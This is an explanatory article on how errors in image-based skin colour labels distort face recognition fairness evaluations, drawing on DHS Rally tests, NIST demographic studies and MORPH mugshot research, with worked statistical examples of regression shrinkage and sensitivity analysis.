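### Errors tied to image quality create a gap

With the real premiums and the guessed labels, the gap was 3.42, larger than the true gap. Errors in the guessed labels varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the postal code, and premiums also vary by postal code. Image quality can distort a face recognition comparison in the same way, because a bad exposure can change both the skin colour label and the similarity score.

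Suppose a test includes 1,000 lighter-skinned and 1,000 darker-skinned people, with one mated pair each. In both groups, 10% of the pairs are underexposed. The system wrongly rejects 10% of underexposed pairs and 1% of the others, regardless of skin colour. The software labels every underexposed face "darker" and labels all other faces correctly.

| Group | Normal pairs | Underexposed pairs | False non-matches | Rate |
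|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter people | 900 | 100 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Darker people | 900 | 100 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Labelled lighter | 900 | 0 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Labelled darker | 900 | 200 | 29 | 2.6% |

Only 100 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, yet the system appears to fail darker-skinned people more than twice as often. If the bad pictures were overexposed and the software labelled them all "lighter", the two failure rates would swap and the system would appear to fail lighter-skinned people more often.

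*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) analyses the same problem for tests that guess a protected characteristic and assign people to a group when the guess passes a threshold. These tests can overestimate or underestimate the gap between groups, depending on how the wrong guesses relate to the outcome.

A simple check is to compare the groups separately within well-exposed and badly exposed pictures. In the example, the false non-match rate for well-exposed pictures is 1% for both labels. But this check can also hide a real disadvantage. Suppose the camera underexposes 20% of darker people's pictures and 10% of lighter people's. The actual false non-match rates are then 2.8% for darker people and 1.9% for lighter people, while the well-exposed pictures still show no gap. An evaluator should therefore report the rates for all pictures as well as for each level of exposure.

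Sometimes the labels are too closely tied to image quality to use at all. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes software for diagnosing skin conditions, tried to sort test images by individual typology angle (ITA). Many images in the "dark" group turned out to be dark because of shadow, hair, the lesion itself or faults in the image. The researchers dropped that breakdown and relied partly on a separate collection of images of dark skin.

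### Noisy lightness readings make race look responsible

To separate the effect of lightness from that of race, evaluators often use regression, which estimates how much a similarity score changes with one variable while the others stay the same. Random error in a single variable weakens that variable's estimated effect. If the variable is correlated with another, the error can also create an apparent effect of the other. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists the belief that such errors can only hide effects among common misperceptions.

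Suppose a similarity score depends on true skin lightness L and not on race:

score = a + β × L + random variation

L has a standard deviation of 1, and β is the change in the score for one standard deviation of lightness. The evaluator has only an image-based reading M, which equals L plus independent noise with variance σ². The regression of the score on M and race then works as follows:

1. Holding race constant leaves only the differences in lightness between people of the same race. Race explained 72% of the variance in colorimeter lightness among the volunteers of Howard and colleagues, so 0.28 of it remains.
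2. The noise is unrelated to race, so all of its variance σ² remains.
3. Real differences in skin therefore make up a share 0.28 / (0.28 + σ²) of the remaining variance in M, and the lightness coefficient shrinks to that share of β.
4. If r is the correlation between M and L, then r² = 1 / (1 + σ²), so σ² = 1/r² − 1.

Together these steps give

surviving share = 0.28 / (0.28 + 1/r² − 1)

The regression attributes the rest of the lightness effect to race. This creates a false difference between the races equal to β × (1 − surviving share) × the difference in their average lightness. The difference in average lightness is about 1.7 standard deviations in Howard and colleagues' sample. The table shows the false difference for each of the three correlations they measured between pictures and the colorimeter, with β set to 0.01 as an illustration.

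| Correlation with the colorimeter | Share of β left without race in the regression | Share left with race | Lightness coefficient with race | False difference between races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 20% | 7% | 0.0007 | 0.016 |
| 0.78 | 61% | 30% | 0.0030 | 0.012 |
| 0.92 | 85% | 61% | 0.0061 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0100 | 0 |

Even the well-controlled webcam pictures, with a correlation of 0.92, lose more than a third of the lightness effect to race.

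The formula assumes that the colorimeter is exact and that the noise is the same for everyone. Evaluators usually use logistic regression when the outcome is binary, such as match or non-match. In that case, the formula only approximates the shrinkage, and only when either the effect or the noise is fairly small, according to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*.

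Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales and drownings to illustrate the problem. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools. In their simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, left a correlation of 0.33. This false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation.

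Larger samples make the mistake more likely, because a statistical test can then detect smaller effects, including false ones. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 30,000 people and weak correlations, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 76% of the time. A face recognition test can therefore make this mistake even with millions of comparisons.

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common when the measurements were moderately reliable. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern arises from assuming that both variables are equally unreliable. When only the control variable is noisy, the false link always grows as that variable becomes less reliable. Face recognition tests are closer to this second case, since people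 can report their own race while software estimates their lightness from pixels. A very bad skin colour reading is therefore unlikely to be safer than a mediocre one.

### A simulation in which race had no effect

Howard and colleagues tested how often an evaluator would draw the wrong conclusion. With real scores nobody knows the true cause, so they simulated scores for their 345 volunteers. No face recognition system produced these scores, and the result says nothing about whether skin lightness or race affects any real system. Each score for a mated pair followed the formula

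score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + noise

Lightness was the colorimeter reading. The researchers rescaled age and lightness to a standard deviation of 1 and drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. The formula did not include race.

They then analysed the scores as an evaluator would, with gender, age, lightness and race as possible explanations. A stepwise procedure added and removed variables to find the model with the lowest value of the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

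AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L̂)

Here k is the number of estimated quantities and L̂ measures how well the model fits, so a variable stays only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it. Howard and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each source of lightness readings, each time drawing 345 people at random with replacement and adding new noise.

| Source of the lightness reading | Selected models that included lightness | Selected models that included race |
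|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Pictures from many devices and several years | 29.2% | 99.6% |

(Howard and colleagues call the wrong inclusion of race a type II error. Statisticians usually call it type I.)

With a sample of this size, AIC keeps a variable that has no effect about 16% of the time, so the 16.5% is not a sign of trouble with the colorimeter. The estimated effect of race in these models was also negligible on average. With the uncontrolled pictures, almost every model wrongly included race, and most wrongly left out lightness. The average lightness coefficient was 0.003 instead of 0.01. That is still larger than the shrinkage formula predicts, probably because the models that kept lightness were those in which chance had made its coefficient large.

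Results for the other picture sets improved as the photography became more controlled. The exact percentages depend on the sample, in which race and lightness were closely linked, and on the effect size and noise level the researchers chose.

A real test on uncontrolled photographs might well find that race predicts scores and lightness does not. The simulation produced this result when lightness was the cause, but a system that responded to race would produce it too, so the result alone would not show which was the cause.

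### One label per person, from several cameras

Giving each person one label, as Matias and colleagues did, prevents a person from changing groups between photographs. This works best when the label comes from pictures outside the test. In the underexposure example, suppose the evaluator has five other pictures of each person, each with its own 10% chance of underexposure, and uses the median reading. Only people with at least three underexposed pictures get the wrong label, about 9 of the 1,000 lighter people. Their test pictures are no more likely to be underexposed than anyone else's, so both groups now show the true rate of 1.9%.

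This remedy fails if a person's pictures share the same fault. An image-based reading can be divided into three parts:

reading = skin lightness + camera error + picture error

Averaging several pictures from one camera reduces the picture error, which varies from picture to picture, but not the camera error, which is the same in all of them. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 units of L* for camera errors and 6 for picture errors, for a combined standard deviation of 10.

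| Pictures averaged per person | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 10, from one camera | 8.2 |
| 100, from one camera | 8.0 |
| 10, from ten cameras | 3.2 |

If one camera photographs everyone, its error shifts all the readings in the same direction. The order of people ranked by skin colour does not change, but some end up in the wrong class. If different offices use different cameras, the error can differ between groups and look like a difference in skin colour.

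Using more cameras doesn't help when they all make the same kind of mistake. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, describe such errors with the formula

reading = ψ + θ × true value + random error

ψ is a constant shift, and θ is less than 1 when the readings compress the differences between people. Cameras that set the exposure from the face do this. If θ is 0.7, two people with L* values of 34 and 66 will appear about 22 units apart instead of 32, however many pictures the evaluator averages. Repeated readings of the same kind cannot reveal ψ or θ, because every reading contains them. The evaluator needs a better instrument for some of the people or has to try a range of plausible values.

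### Repeating the analysis with other labels

Suppose a test shows false non-match rates of 1.6% and 2.4% for two groups of equal size, and the evaluator doesn't know how many labels are wrong. If the errors are random and equally common in both groups, the evaluator can calculate what the true rates would be for each possible share of swapped labels. Trying a range of values like this is called sensitivity analysis.

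| Share of each group swapped | True rate, lighter | True rate, darker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 points |
| 20% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.3 points |
| 30% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
| 40% | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |

Given the data, the share cannot be between 40% and 50%, because that would require a negative error rate. Measuring even a few dozen of the people with a colorimeter would further narrow the range of possible shares.

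The evaluator can also repeat the comparison with labels from a different method or with different class limits. If the conclusion holds under human ratings, corrected pixel readings and a second set of limits, it probably does not depend on the errors of any one of them. Kalb and colleagues found that their skin lesion classifier's pattern of accuracy reversed when they changed the labelling method.

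Cabanas and colleagues compared the skin colour groups on which their emotion software performed best and worst, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found. The gap was 0.050 with ITA groups and 0.080 with groups based on lightness and hue. They suggest that the larger gap may come from more accurate grouping. This is possible because random mislabelling shrinks gaps, but labels tied to image quality can enlarge them, so a larger gap is not evidence of better labels.

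Chance could also explain the difference. The dark lightness-and-hue group has 52 images, so if the software is right about 40% of the time, its measured accuracy on that group has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, designed statistical tests that account for errors in demographic labels. They labelled faces by gender and age with FairFace, an existing method, and by Fitzpatrick class with a network they trained. Their tests examine whether a face collection represents groups equally, so an evaluator would have to adapt them to compare error rates.

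### Modelling the error

If a colorimeter reading exists for some of the people, the evaluator can correct the regression itself. Keogh and White describe the most common method, regression calibration. For skin lightness it would work like this:

1. Measure a random subset of the people with the colorimeter.
2. In that subset, fit a formula that predicts colorimeter lightness from the image-based reading, race and the other variables in the final analysis.
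3. Use the formula to predict lightness for everyone.
4. Run the regression of the scores with the predicted lightness in place of the image-based reading.

If the fourth step includes race, the second step has to include it too. Otherwise, the prediction leaves out the difference between racial groups that caused the false effect.

Without colorimeter readings, a second image-based reading can show how noisy the first one is, but only if the errors in the two readings are unrelated. Two pictures from the same camera would share some errors, making the readings look more reliable than they are.

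The correction removes the average shrinkage but cannot recover lost information. To separate the effect of lightness from that of race as precisely as a colorimeter would allow, an evaluator must multiply the number of people tested by about 1 divided by the surviving share. That means about 1.6 times as many people at a correlation of 0.92, 3.3 times at 0.78 and 15 times at 0.45, even if the evaluator knows the size of the noise exactly.

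Regression calibration also assumes that the labelling error is unrelated to the outcome, which is false when the same underexposed picture supplies both the label and the similarity score. Keogh and White discuss two other methods, moment reconstruction and multiple imputation, that can allow for such a link.

### Choosing the variables beforehand

Howard and colleagues advise evaluators to choose between two correlated variables before the analysis, or to be cautious about the best-fitting model. Otherwise, a selection procedure could replace lightness with race merely because people reported their race accurately and the lightness readings were noisy.

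Whether to include race in the regression should depend on the question. An evaluator who wants to know whether errors rise as skin gets darker, for whatever reason, can leave race out. The regression then recovers more of the lightness effect despite the noise, 61% instead of 30% at a correlation of 0.78. But the lightness coefficient will also include any effect of race itself, such as a system's poor training on the faces of one group.

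An evaluator who wants to know whether skin lightness matters apart from race has to keep both variables in the regression, and needs precise lightness readings that vary widely within each racial group.

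## What face recognition tests show about skin colour and image brightness

Reports on face recognition often fail to distinguish higher error rates for people with darker skin from higher error rates on photographs in which the face is too dark or too bright. Cameras underexpose dark skin more easily than light skin, so when errors are more common for darker faces, the cause may be the skin, the photograph or both. Researchers can separate these causes if they measured skin colour with an instrument or in a controlled photograph taken for the purpose. This is much harder if they took the skin colour label from the same photograph used to test the system.

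A poor photograph mostly lowers the similarity scores of mated pairs (two photographs of the same person), which causes false non-matches. False matches happen when a system scores two different people as too similar, and they occur even when both photographs are excellent.

### Eleven cameras and one matching algorithm

Since 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products at the Maryland Test Facility in events called Biometric Technology Rallies. Volunteers walk up to an unstaffed camera, as at a busy border checkpoint, and software compares the new picture with earlier ones.

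In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed the first Rally, in which 363 volunteers used 11 camera systems. They scored all the pictures with the same matching algorithm, so any difference between the systems came from the cameras. As Krishnapriya and colleagues explain, the skin colour label came from a separate enrolment photograph with an 18% grey background. An underexposed checkpoint picture could therefore lower a person's score without changing their label. Similar skin colour readings, taken with a webcam and a grey background, later correlated at 0.92 with colorimeter readings.

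People with darker skin waited longer for the camera to take a picture, and pairs of images of the same person scored lower when that person had darker skin. The size of the effect on scores depended on the camera. Since the algorithm stayed the same, at least part of this effect must arise when the camera takes the picture.

Lightness also predicted scores better than self-reported race did. Random errors in the lightness reading cannot explain this result, because they make an effect of lightness look like an effect of race.

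### Homeland Security's later tests

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) repeated the analysis for 148 combinations of a camera and an algorithm, using 422 volunteers from the 2019 Rally and 560 from the 2020 Rally. For each combination they modelled the mated scores with eight factors: gender, eyewear, race, eye colour, handedness, age, height and measured skin lightness. They then dropped the factors that did not improve the model enough.

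Lightness remained in 61% of the models and race in 6%, and every model with race also included lightness. The final selection used the Akaike criterion, which on its own keeps a variable with no effect about 16% of the time, so race appeared no more often than expected by chance. With noisy lightness readings, race would probably have appeared far more often, as it did in Howard and colleagues' simulation. However, the 148 results are not independent, because the same volunteers and pictures recur in many combinations.

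After the 2021 Rally, Vemury and Sirotin reported that skin colour affected mated scores in 85 of 158 combinations. The department's full report gave a slightly higher share, with 57% of models producing lower scores for darker skin, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023). Eyewear affected 96% of the models.

Vemury and Sirotin found the link between skin colour and scores among Black volunteers but not among White ones. An effect that was equal across the whole range of skin colour would appear in both groups. Underexposure would produce this pattern, because it destroys detail only once a face is dark enough. Vemury and Sirotin suspect that poor pictures explain some of the effects.

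A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the threshold. In the 2021 Rally, the median system identified 97% of lighter-skinned volunteers and 93% of darker-skinned ones, so it failed to identify darker-skinned volunteers more than twice as often (7% compared with 3%). The best systems identified more than 98% of each group, and the worst had a gap of 10 percentage points.

In the 2022 Rally, 575 volunteers tested four camera systems, each combined with ten algorithms. Sirotin told Nextgov that errors generally came from the cameras and that the algorithms had "improved drastically" (*DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground*, 2023). Some systems exposed darker skin badly and, to a lesser extent, very light skin, according to MeriTalk's *DHS report facial rec results promising despite tech issues*.

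The US Department of Homeland Security reported in January 2025 on face recognition systems it uses or plans to use. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that identity-checking units at airport security captured and matched faces more than 99% of the time, with no significant difference by skin tone, age, gender or race. The test had more than 1,600 volunteers. If all of them used the units, a failure rate below 1% means about 16 failures at most, too few to reveal a moderate difference between groups.

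A prototype for the faster PreCheck lanes did worse, capturing a face for 88% to 97% of volunteers, with less success for darker skin, according to MeriTalk. The airport security agency added a manual photograph, which takes two or three seconds. In some border control uses, matching rates differed by up to 2 or 3 percentage points across skin tones, races and ages, and the lowest success rate for any group was 97%, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

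### Faces that the software never finds

A face recognition system must detect a face in an image before it can match the face. People whose faces it fails to detect get no similarity score, so a test that counts only matching errors leaves them out.

In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), Cook, Cuffney and colleagues reported on two camera systems that were about to go into wide use for travellers. The same 624 volunteers used both systems, and staff measured the skin of each volunteer's temples with the DSM III colorimeter. System A failed to get an acceptable picture of 2 people, and system B failed for 44. System B failed for 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of White volunteers. Its failure rate varied far more with measured skin lightness, from 0% of volunteers with an L* of about 54 or 55 to 17.7% of those in the darkest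 band, with an L* of 33 or less.

System B found faces with a Haar cascade, an older method from the free software library OpenCV. The method searches for patterns of lighter and darker rectangles, such as eyes that are darker than the cheeks below them. These patterns are weaker in a dim picture with little contrast. To test whether the detector was the cause, the researchers ran three free detectors on system A's pictures and on controlled enrolment portraits of the same people. The table shows how often each detector missed the face.

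| Detector | Enrolment portraits | System A's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib's older detector | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The older detectors worked well only on good portraits. System A's pictures still contained enough detail to find every face, since the neural network found them all. The failures thus came from using old detectors on ordinary checkpoint pictures, and using either good portraits or the neural network would have prevented nearly all of them.

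Cook and colleagues modelled the chance p that the Haar cascade would miss a face in system A's pictures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.00 − 1.00 × lightness + 1.46 × head covering + 2.00 × glasses

Lightness is measured in standard deviations from the volunteers' average, and the other two variables are 1 if the person wears the item and 0 if not. For someone wearing neither item, p is 1.8% at average lightness and 4.7% at one standard deviation darker. It is 24.3% for the darkest-skinned volunteer, who is 2.87 standard deviations below the average, and 0.28% for the lightest. The 24.3% figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points because few volunteers had such dark skin.

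The colorimeter measured skin colour by touching the skin, so errors in the pictures could not affect the labels. The finding that these two detectors miss darker-skinned people more often is therefore among the most secure in this field. The finding about race is weaker because the researchers dropped race from their model using the Bayesian information criterion. In a sample of this size, that criterion adds a penalty of about 6.4 points for each estimated quantity, compared with 2 for the Akaike criterion. With only 52 missed faces, it could have excluded race even if race had a moderate effect.

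### When the labels come from the photographs

Large photo archives have no instrument readings of skin colour, so researchers label people from their pictures. In *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone* (2020), Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of skin colour on false matches by studying only Black men in the MORPH mugshots. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by the same teams, describes the experiment. As in the group's 2021 study of mugshots, three people rated skin from I to VI. They rated pictures from two sets of non-mated pairs, which show different people. One set had middling similarity scores, and the other had scores just above the level that one non-mated pair in 10,000 exceeds. The researchers compared the sets using two matching algorithms, ArcFace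 and an older network.

The skin ratings barely differed between the two samples, although the sample with high scores should contain more pictures rated IV to VI if darker skin caused false matches. In both samples V was the most common rating, followed by IV, VI and III. The researchers got the same result after correcting the colours with the grey background and adding software ratings.

Errors in the ratings could have hidden a small effect, but probably not a large one. If type VI made up 20% of the ordinary sample and 33% of the high-scoring one, and wrong ratings removed 60% of the difference, about 5 percentage points would remain. With a thousand pictures in each sample, as in the group's 2021 study, that is more than twice the standard error. Almost no picture was rated I or II, so the study cannot show whether false matches differ between light and dark skin in general.

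The labels were noisy. In the review's example of one man with 150 mugshots, software mostly placed him in skin types I to III before colour correction, because of highlights on his forehead, nose and cheeks, and mostly in types III to V afterwards.

Krishnapriya and colleagues did report that pairs of different men with the same skin rating were more common among the high scores. Two men are more likely to be mistaken for each other if their skin looks equally light or dark, whatever the shade.

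Boyu Lu and colleagues (2019) instead used web photographs of celebrities from a US research programme called Janus. Online workers had rated the skin from 1 to 6. Accuracy fell steadily from type 1 to type 5, but was higher for type 6 than for type 5. This result is much less reliable than those from the Rallies, for three reasons. A dim photograph can make a person look darker and also lower their score, which creates a trend even if skin colour has no effect. Workers who recognised a celebrity may have rated the person's race instead of the picture. And the researchers compared ROC curves, which plot correct matches against false matches over all thresholds.

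Comparing groups by their ROC curves effectively gives each group its own threshold, whereas most real systems use one threshold for everybody. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) warn in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US standards agency NIST, that such comparisons hide differences in false match rates.

### Pairs that are too dark or too bright

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in the images rather than people's actual skin colour. For each of 127,319 MORPH mugshots, they averaged the grey level of the facial skin on a scale from 0 to 255. They excluded the eyes, eyebrows and nose, and everything below the nose, where men may have beards. The average was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for White men and 191 for White women.

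They then sorted the pictures into five ranges: the darkest 5%, the next 10%, the middle 70%, the next 10% and the brightest 5%. For each algorithm they set one threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.01% among White men. The table shows ArcFace's false match rates for some kinds of pair. A dash marks kinds with fewer than a million pairs.

| Group | Both in the darkest 5% | Both in the middle 70% | Both in the brightest 5% | One fairly dark, one fairly bright |
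|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | – | 0.0096% | 0.0255% | 0.0052% |
| White women | – | 0.0359% | 0.1014% | – |
| Black men | 0.0462% | 0.0374% | – | 0.0168% |
| Black women | 0.5188% | 0.3273% | – | 0.1362% |

Two pictures that are both too dark or both too bright produce more false matches than two of medium brightness. The increase is about 24% for very dark pairs of Black men and nearly threefold for very bright pairs of White women. A commercial algorithm showed a similar pattern. The likely reason is that very dark and very bright pictures show less facial detail, which makes different faces look alike. Wu and colleagues found that brightness varied most across each face in pictures of medium brightness and much less in very dark or very bright ones.

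Image pairs that differ strongly in brightness produce fewer false matches, but this is no advantage overall. Two images of the same person also score lower when they differ in brightness, so the system rejects more genuine matches.

Brightness therefore affects errors, but the researchers' counts suggest that it doesn't explain the gap in false matches between Black and White people. Averaging the false match rates for the pair types they list, weighted by the number of pairs in each, gives ArcFace an overall rate of about 0.036% for Black men and 0.010% for White men, a ratio of 3.6. When both pictures are in the middle brightness range, the ratio is 3.9. For Black and White women, the ratio is about 8 overall and 9 in the middle range, so discarding every badly exposed picture would not have narrowed the gap for either men or women.

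This is only a rough test, since the middle range is wide and Black faces are probably still darker within it. But its result agrees with *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019), which compares scores from four algorithms. Average image quality differed between Black and White people's pictures, but this did not account for the differences in scores.

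The commercial algorithm was tested on the same photographs, and in the middle range its false match rate was 65% lower for Black men than for White men. The men's skin and the lighting were the same, so the direction of the gap depended on the algorithm.

### What d′ measures

Wu and colleagues also report d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which expresses the distance between two sets of scores in units of their typical spread:

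d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets. The averages are the same when d′ is 0, and two bell-shaped sets hardly overlap when d′ is around 9.

Wu and colleagues use d′, which measures the distance between the scores of mated and non-mated pairs, so a higher value is better. With pictures in the middle range, ArcFace's d′ was 9.9 for Black men, 8.9 for White men, 8.3 for White women and 8.2 for Black women. By this measure ArcFace works best for Black men, although it produces almost four times as many false matches for them as for White men. This is because both sets of scores in the MORPH pictures are higher for Black people than for White people, which d′ does not measure. A shared threshold therefore accepts more false matches for Black people and rejects fewer genuine ones.

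Using d′, the researchers found that the best brightness level was between about 160 and 205 for all four groups. About 60% of White people's pictures fell within this range, but only 24% of Black men's and 28% of Black women's did. They recommend adjusting the light for each person until the face is within the range. This would probably help people with darker skin, but it would remove most of the differences that image-based readings of skin colour rely on, as a camera does when it sets the exposure from the face.

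### Selecting pairs with similar brightness

*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) uses d′ for a different comparison, between the mated scores of Black women and White women. A low d′ is better here because it means the two groups score alike. In the MORPH mugshots, White women had the lower mated scores, so the gap put them at a disadvantage.

The researchers took the median grey level of the facial skin in each picture and calculated the difference between the two pictures in each pair. For each White woman's pair, they looked for a Black woman's pair with the same difference. They then kept the pairs with the smallest differences.

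| Pairs kept per group | Average difference in brightness (of 255 levels) | d′ between the groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, unselected | not given | 0.52 | – |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.39 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 46.8% |

If the scores are normally distributed, a d′ of 0.52 means that a randomly picked mated pair from a Black woman scores higher than one from a White woman about 64% of the time. At a d′ of 0.28 this happens 58% of the time, and with no gap it would be 50%. Average scores rose by 4.2% for White women and 1.4% for Black women in the smallest set.

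In another experiment, Pangelinan and colleagues looked at the distribution of skin-pixel brightness within each picture. Some pictures had one peak, or common brightness level, and others had two or more. Many of the single-peak pictures of White women were overexposed. The researchers kept 3,000 pairs per group in which at least one picture had three or more peaks and neither had just one. This cut d′ by 57.6%.

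These results, including the steady fall in the table, suggest that light contributes to the gap, but they do not prove it, because the researchers chose pairs from an archive instead of changing the light. The 1,000 best-matched pairs are 3% of the White women's pairs and about 1% of the Black women's. Two mugshots with almost identical brightness may also have been taken at the same police office or close together in time, and a face changes less in a month than in five years. Grother and colleagues point out that the time between photographs strongly affects false non-matches and could explain differences between racial groups in mugshots. Pangelinan and colleagues did not match the pairs on time or place.

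The 57.6% figure has another weakness. The researchers calculated d′ for all six combinations of picture type, then built their sets from the three with clearly smaller gaps. This made a reduction almost certain on the same data, and only new photographs could show how much of it would remain. The two groups also still differed in brightness after the selection. In pictures with three or more peaks, the median grey level was 179 for White women and 137 for Black women.

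In a stronger test, evaluators would photograph the same people several times on the same day and change only the exposure. With pictures like those Busch and colleagues took at five exposures, they could measure how far each person's scores fall as the exposure changes, and whether the scores fall further for people with darker skin.

### Does the label describe the person or the picture?

Researchers disagree about which colour evaluators should use in face recognition tests. Thong and colleagues favour apparent colour, the colour of the face in the image. Results from Wu and colleagues give this view some support, because image brightness predicted errors within each group they studied. A matching algorithm also cannot distinguish a face that is dark because of melanin from one that is dark because of dim lighting. Evaluators can compute apparent colour for old image archives, for which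 measured skin colour is usually unavailable.

Critics object that apparent skin colour depends on both the person and the picture. Sirotin and Vemury, like the ISO standard, treat a demographic group as a property of the person and image quality as a property of the picture. When the two vary together, an evaluator cannot tell whether a gap between groups comes from the algorithm or from the pictures. Lu (the creator of the TrueSkin dataset, not the author of the web study above) gives two examples of how far apparent colour can differ from a person's skin colour. Light from behind makes a person with brown skin look dark in one image, and strong reflections make a tan face look light in the other.

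The dispute matters because skin colour may affect a score through the brightness of the picture. Darker skin reflects less light, so the camera may record a darker picture, in which the algorithm may find less detail. Suppose each unit of skin lightness lost makes the picture one unit darker, each unit of picture brightness lost lowers a mated score by 0.005, and skin has no other effect. A regression of the score on skin lightness alone gives skin lightness a coefficient of 0.005. If the evaluator adds picture brightness to the regression, that coefficient falls to zero.

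Both results are correct and should be reported. The coefficient of 0.005 measures the disadvantage that people with darker skin experience when they use the system, which reporting only the zero would hide. The zero means that the algorithm treats equally exposed faces alike, so the engineers should work on the camera. Someone who saw only the 0.005 might retrain the algorithm instead, even though it did not cause the difference.

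To separate the effects of skin colour and image brightness, an evaluator needs a skin colour label for each person that does not depend on the test pictures, and a brightness reading for each picture. Apparent skin colour in the picture is a good brightness reading, but if it is also used as the skin colour label, a regression cannot estimate the two effects separately.

### How NIST groups people

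NIST runs the largest public tests of face recognition algorithms and does not use skin colour labels. Its 2019 study tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, grouped by sex, age, and either race or country of birth. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For visa, immigration and border photographs, Grother and colleagues used country of birth. They limited this analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable substitute for race.

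NIST says it did not relate errors to skin tone because estimating skin tone would require another algorithm, which might itself work differently for different groups. It used official records such as country of birth instead, so its labels do not change with the light, the camera or the opinions of raters.

The current tables, on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, group people by region of birth, age group and sex. Five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 groups. NIST calculates false match rates by comparing high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region. Each algorithm has one threshold, set to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. For each algorithm, the tables list the worst and best groups, the ratio between them, and regional ratios such as East Africa to Eastern Europe, averaged over the ten combinations of age and sex. The tables also give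 false non-match rates by region of birth, based on comparisons of airport entry photographs with better portraits. NIST also reports errors by sex and region of birth for its one-to-many tests, which search large databases. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps remained in the results published in September.

The country groups in NIST's 2019 study include no skin colour data, but they still provide useful evidence about skin colour. False match rates were high for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and they differed by a factor of 100 between some countries. Measured skin colour in China and Japan is mostly light or intermediate, so dark skin cannot be the general cause of high false match rates. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian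 faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data matter. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar face shapes, and notes that they occur in images of the highest quality.

The differences in false non-match rates seem instead to come from the pictures. In US mugshots, which police take with a standard set-up, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates. In border photographs, which are of lower quality, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The gaps between groups were smaller than for false matches, usually less than a factor of three. NIST says that bad photography can raise the rate for one group, for example by underexposing dark skin or overexposing light skin. This fits the Homeland Security tests, in which skin colour mattered most for some cameras and hardly at all for others.

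NIST's approach cannot measure the effect of skin colour directly. People born in East Africa and Eastern Europe differ in skin colour, in face shape and in how many similar faces developers had for training, and a ratio between the two regions combines the effects of all three. People born in the same region also vary in skin colour, so a system that fails only the darkest-skinned among them could still have an acceptable average. The government collections do not record skin colour, and estimating it from the photographs would reintroduce the errors that NIST's current groups avoid.
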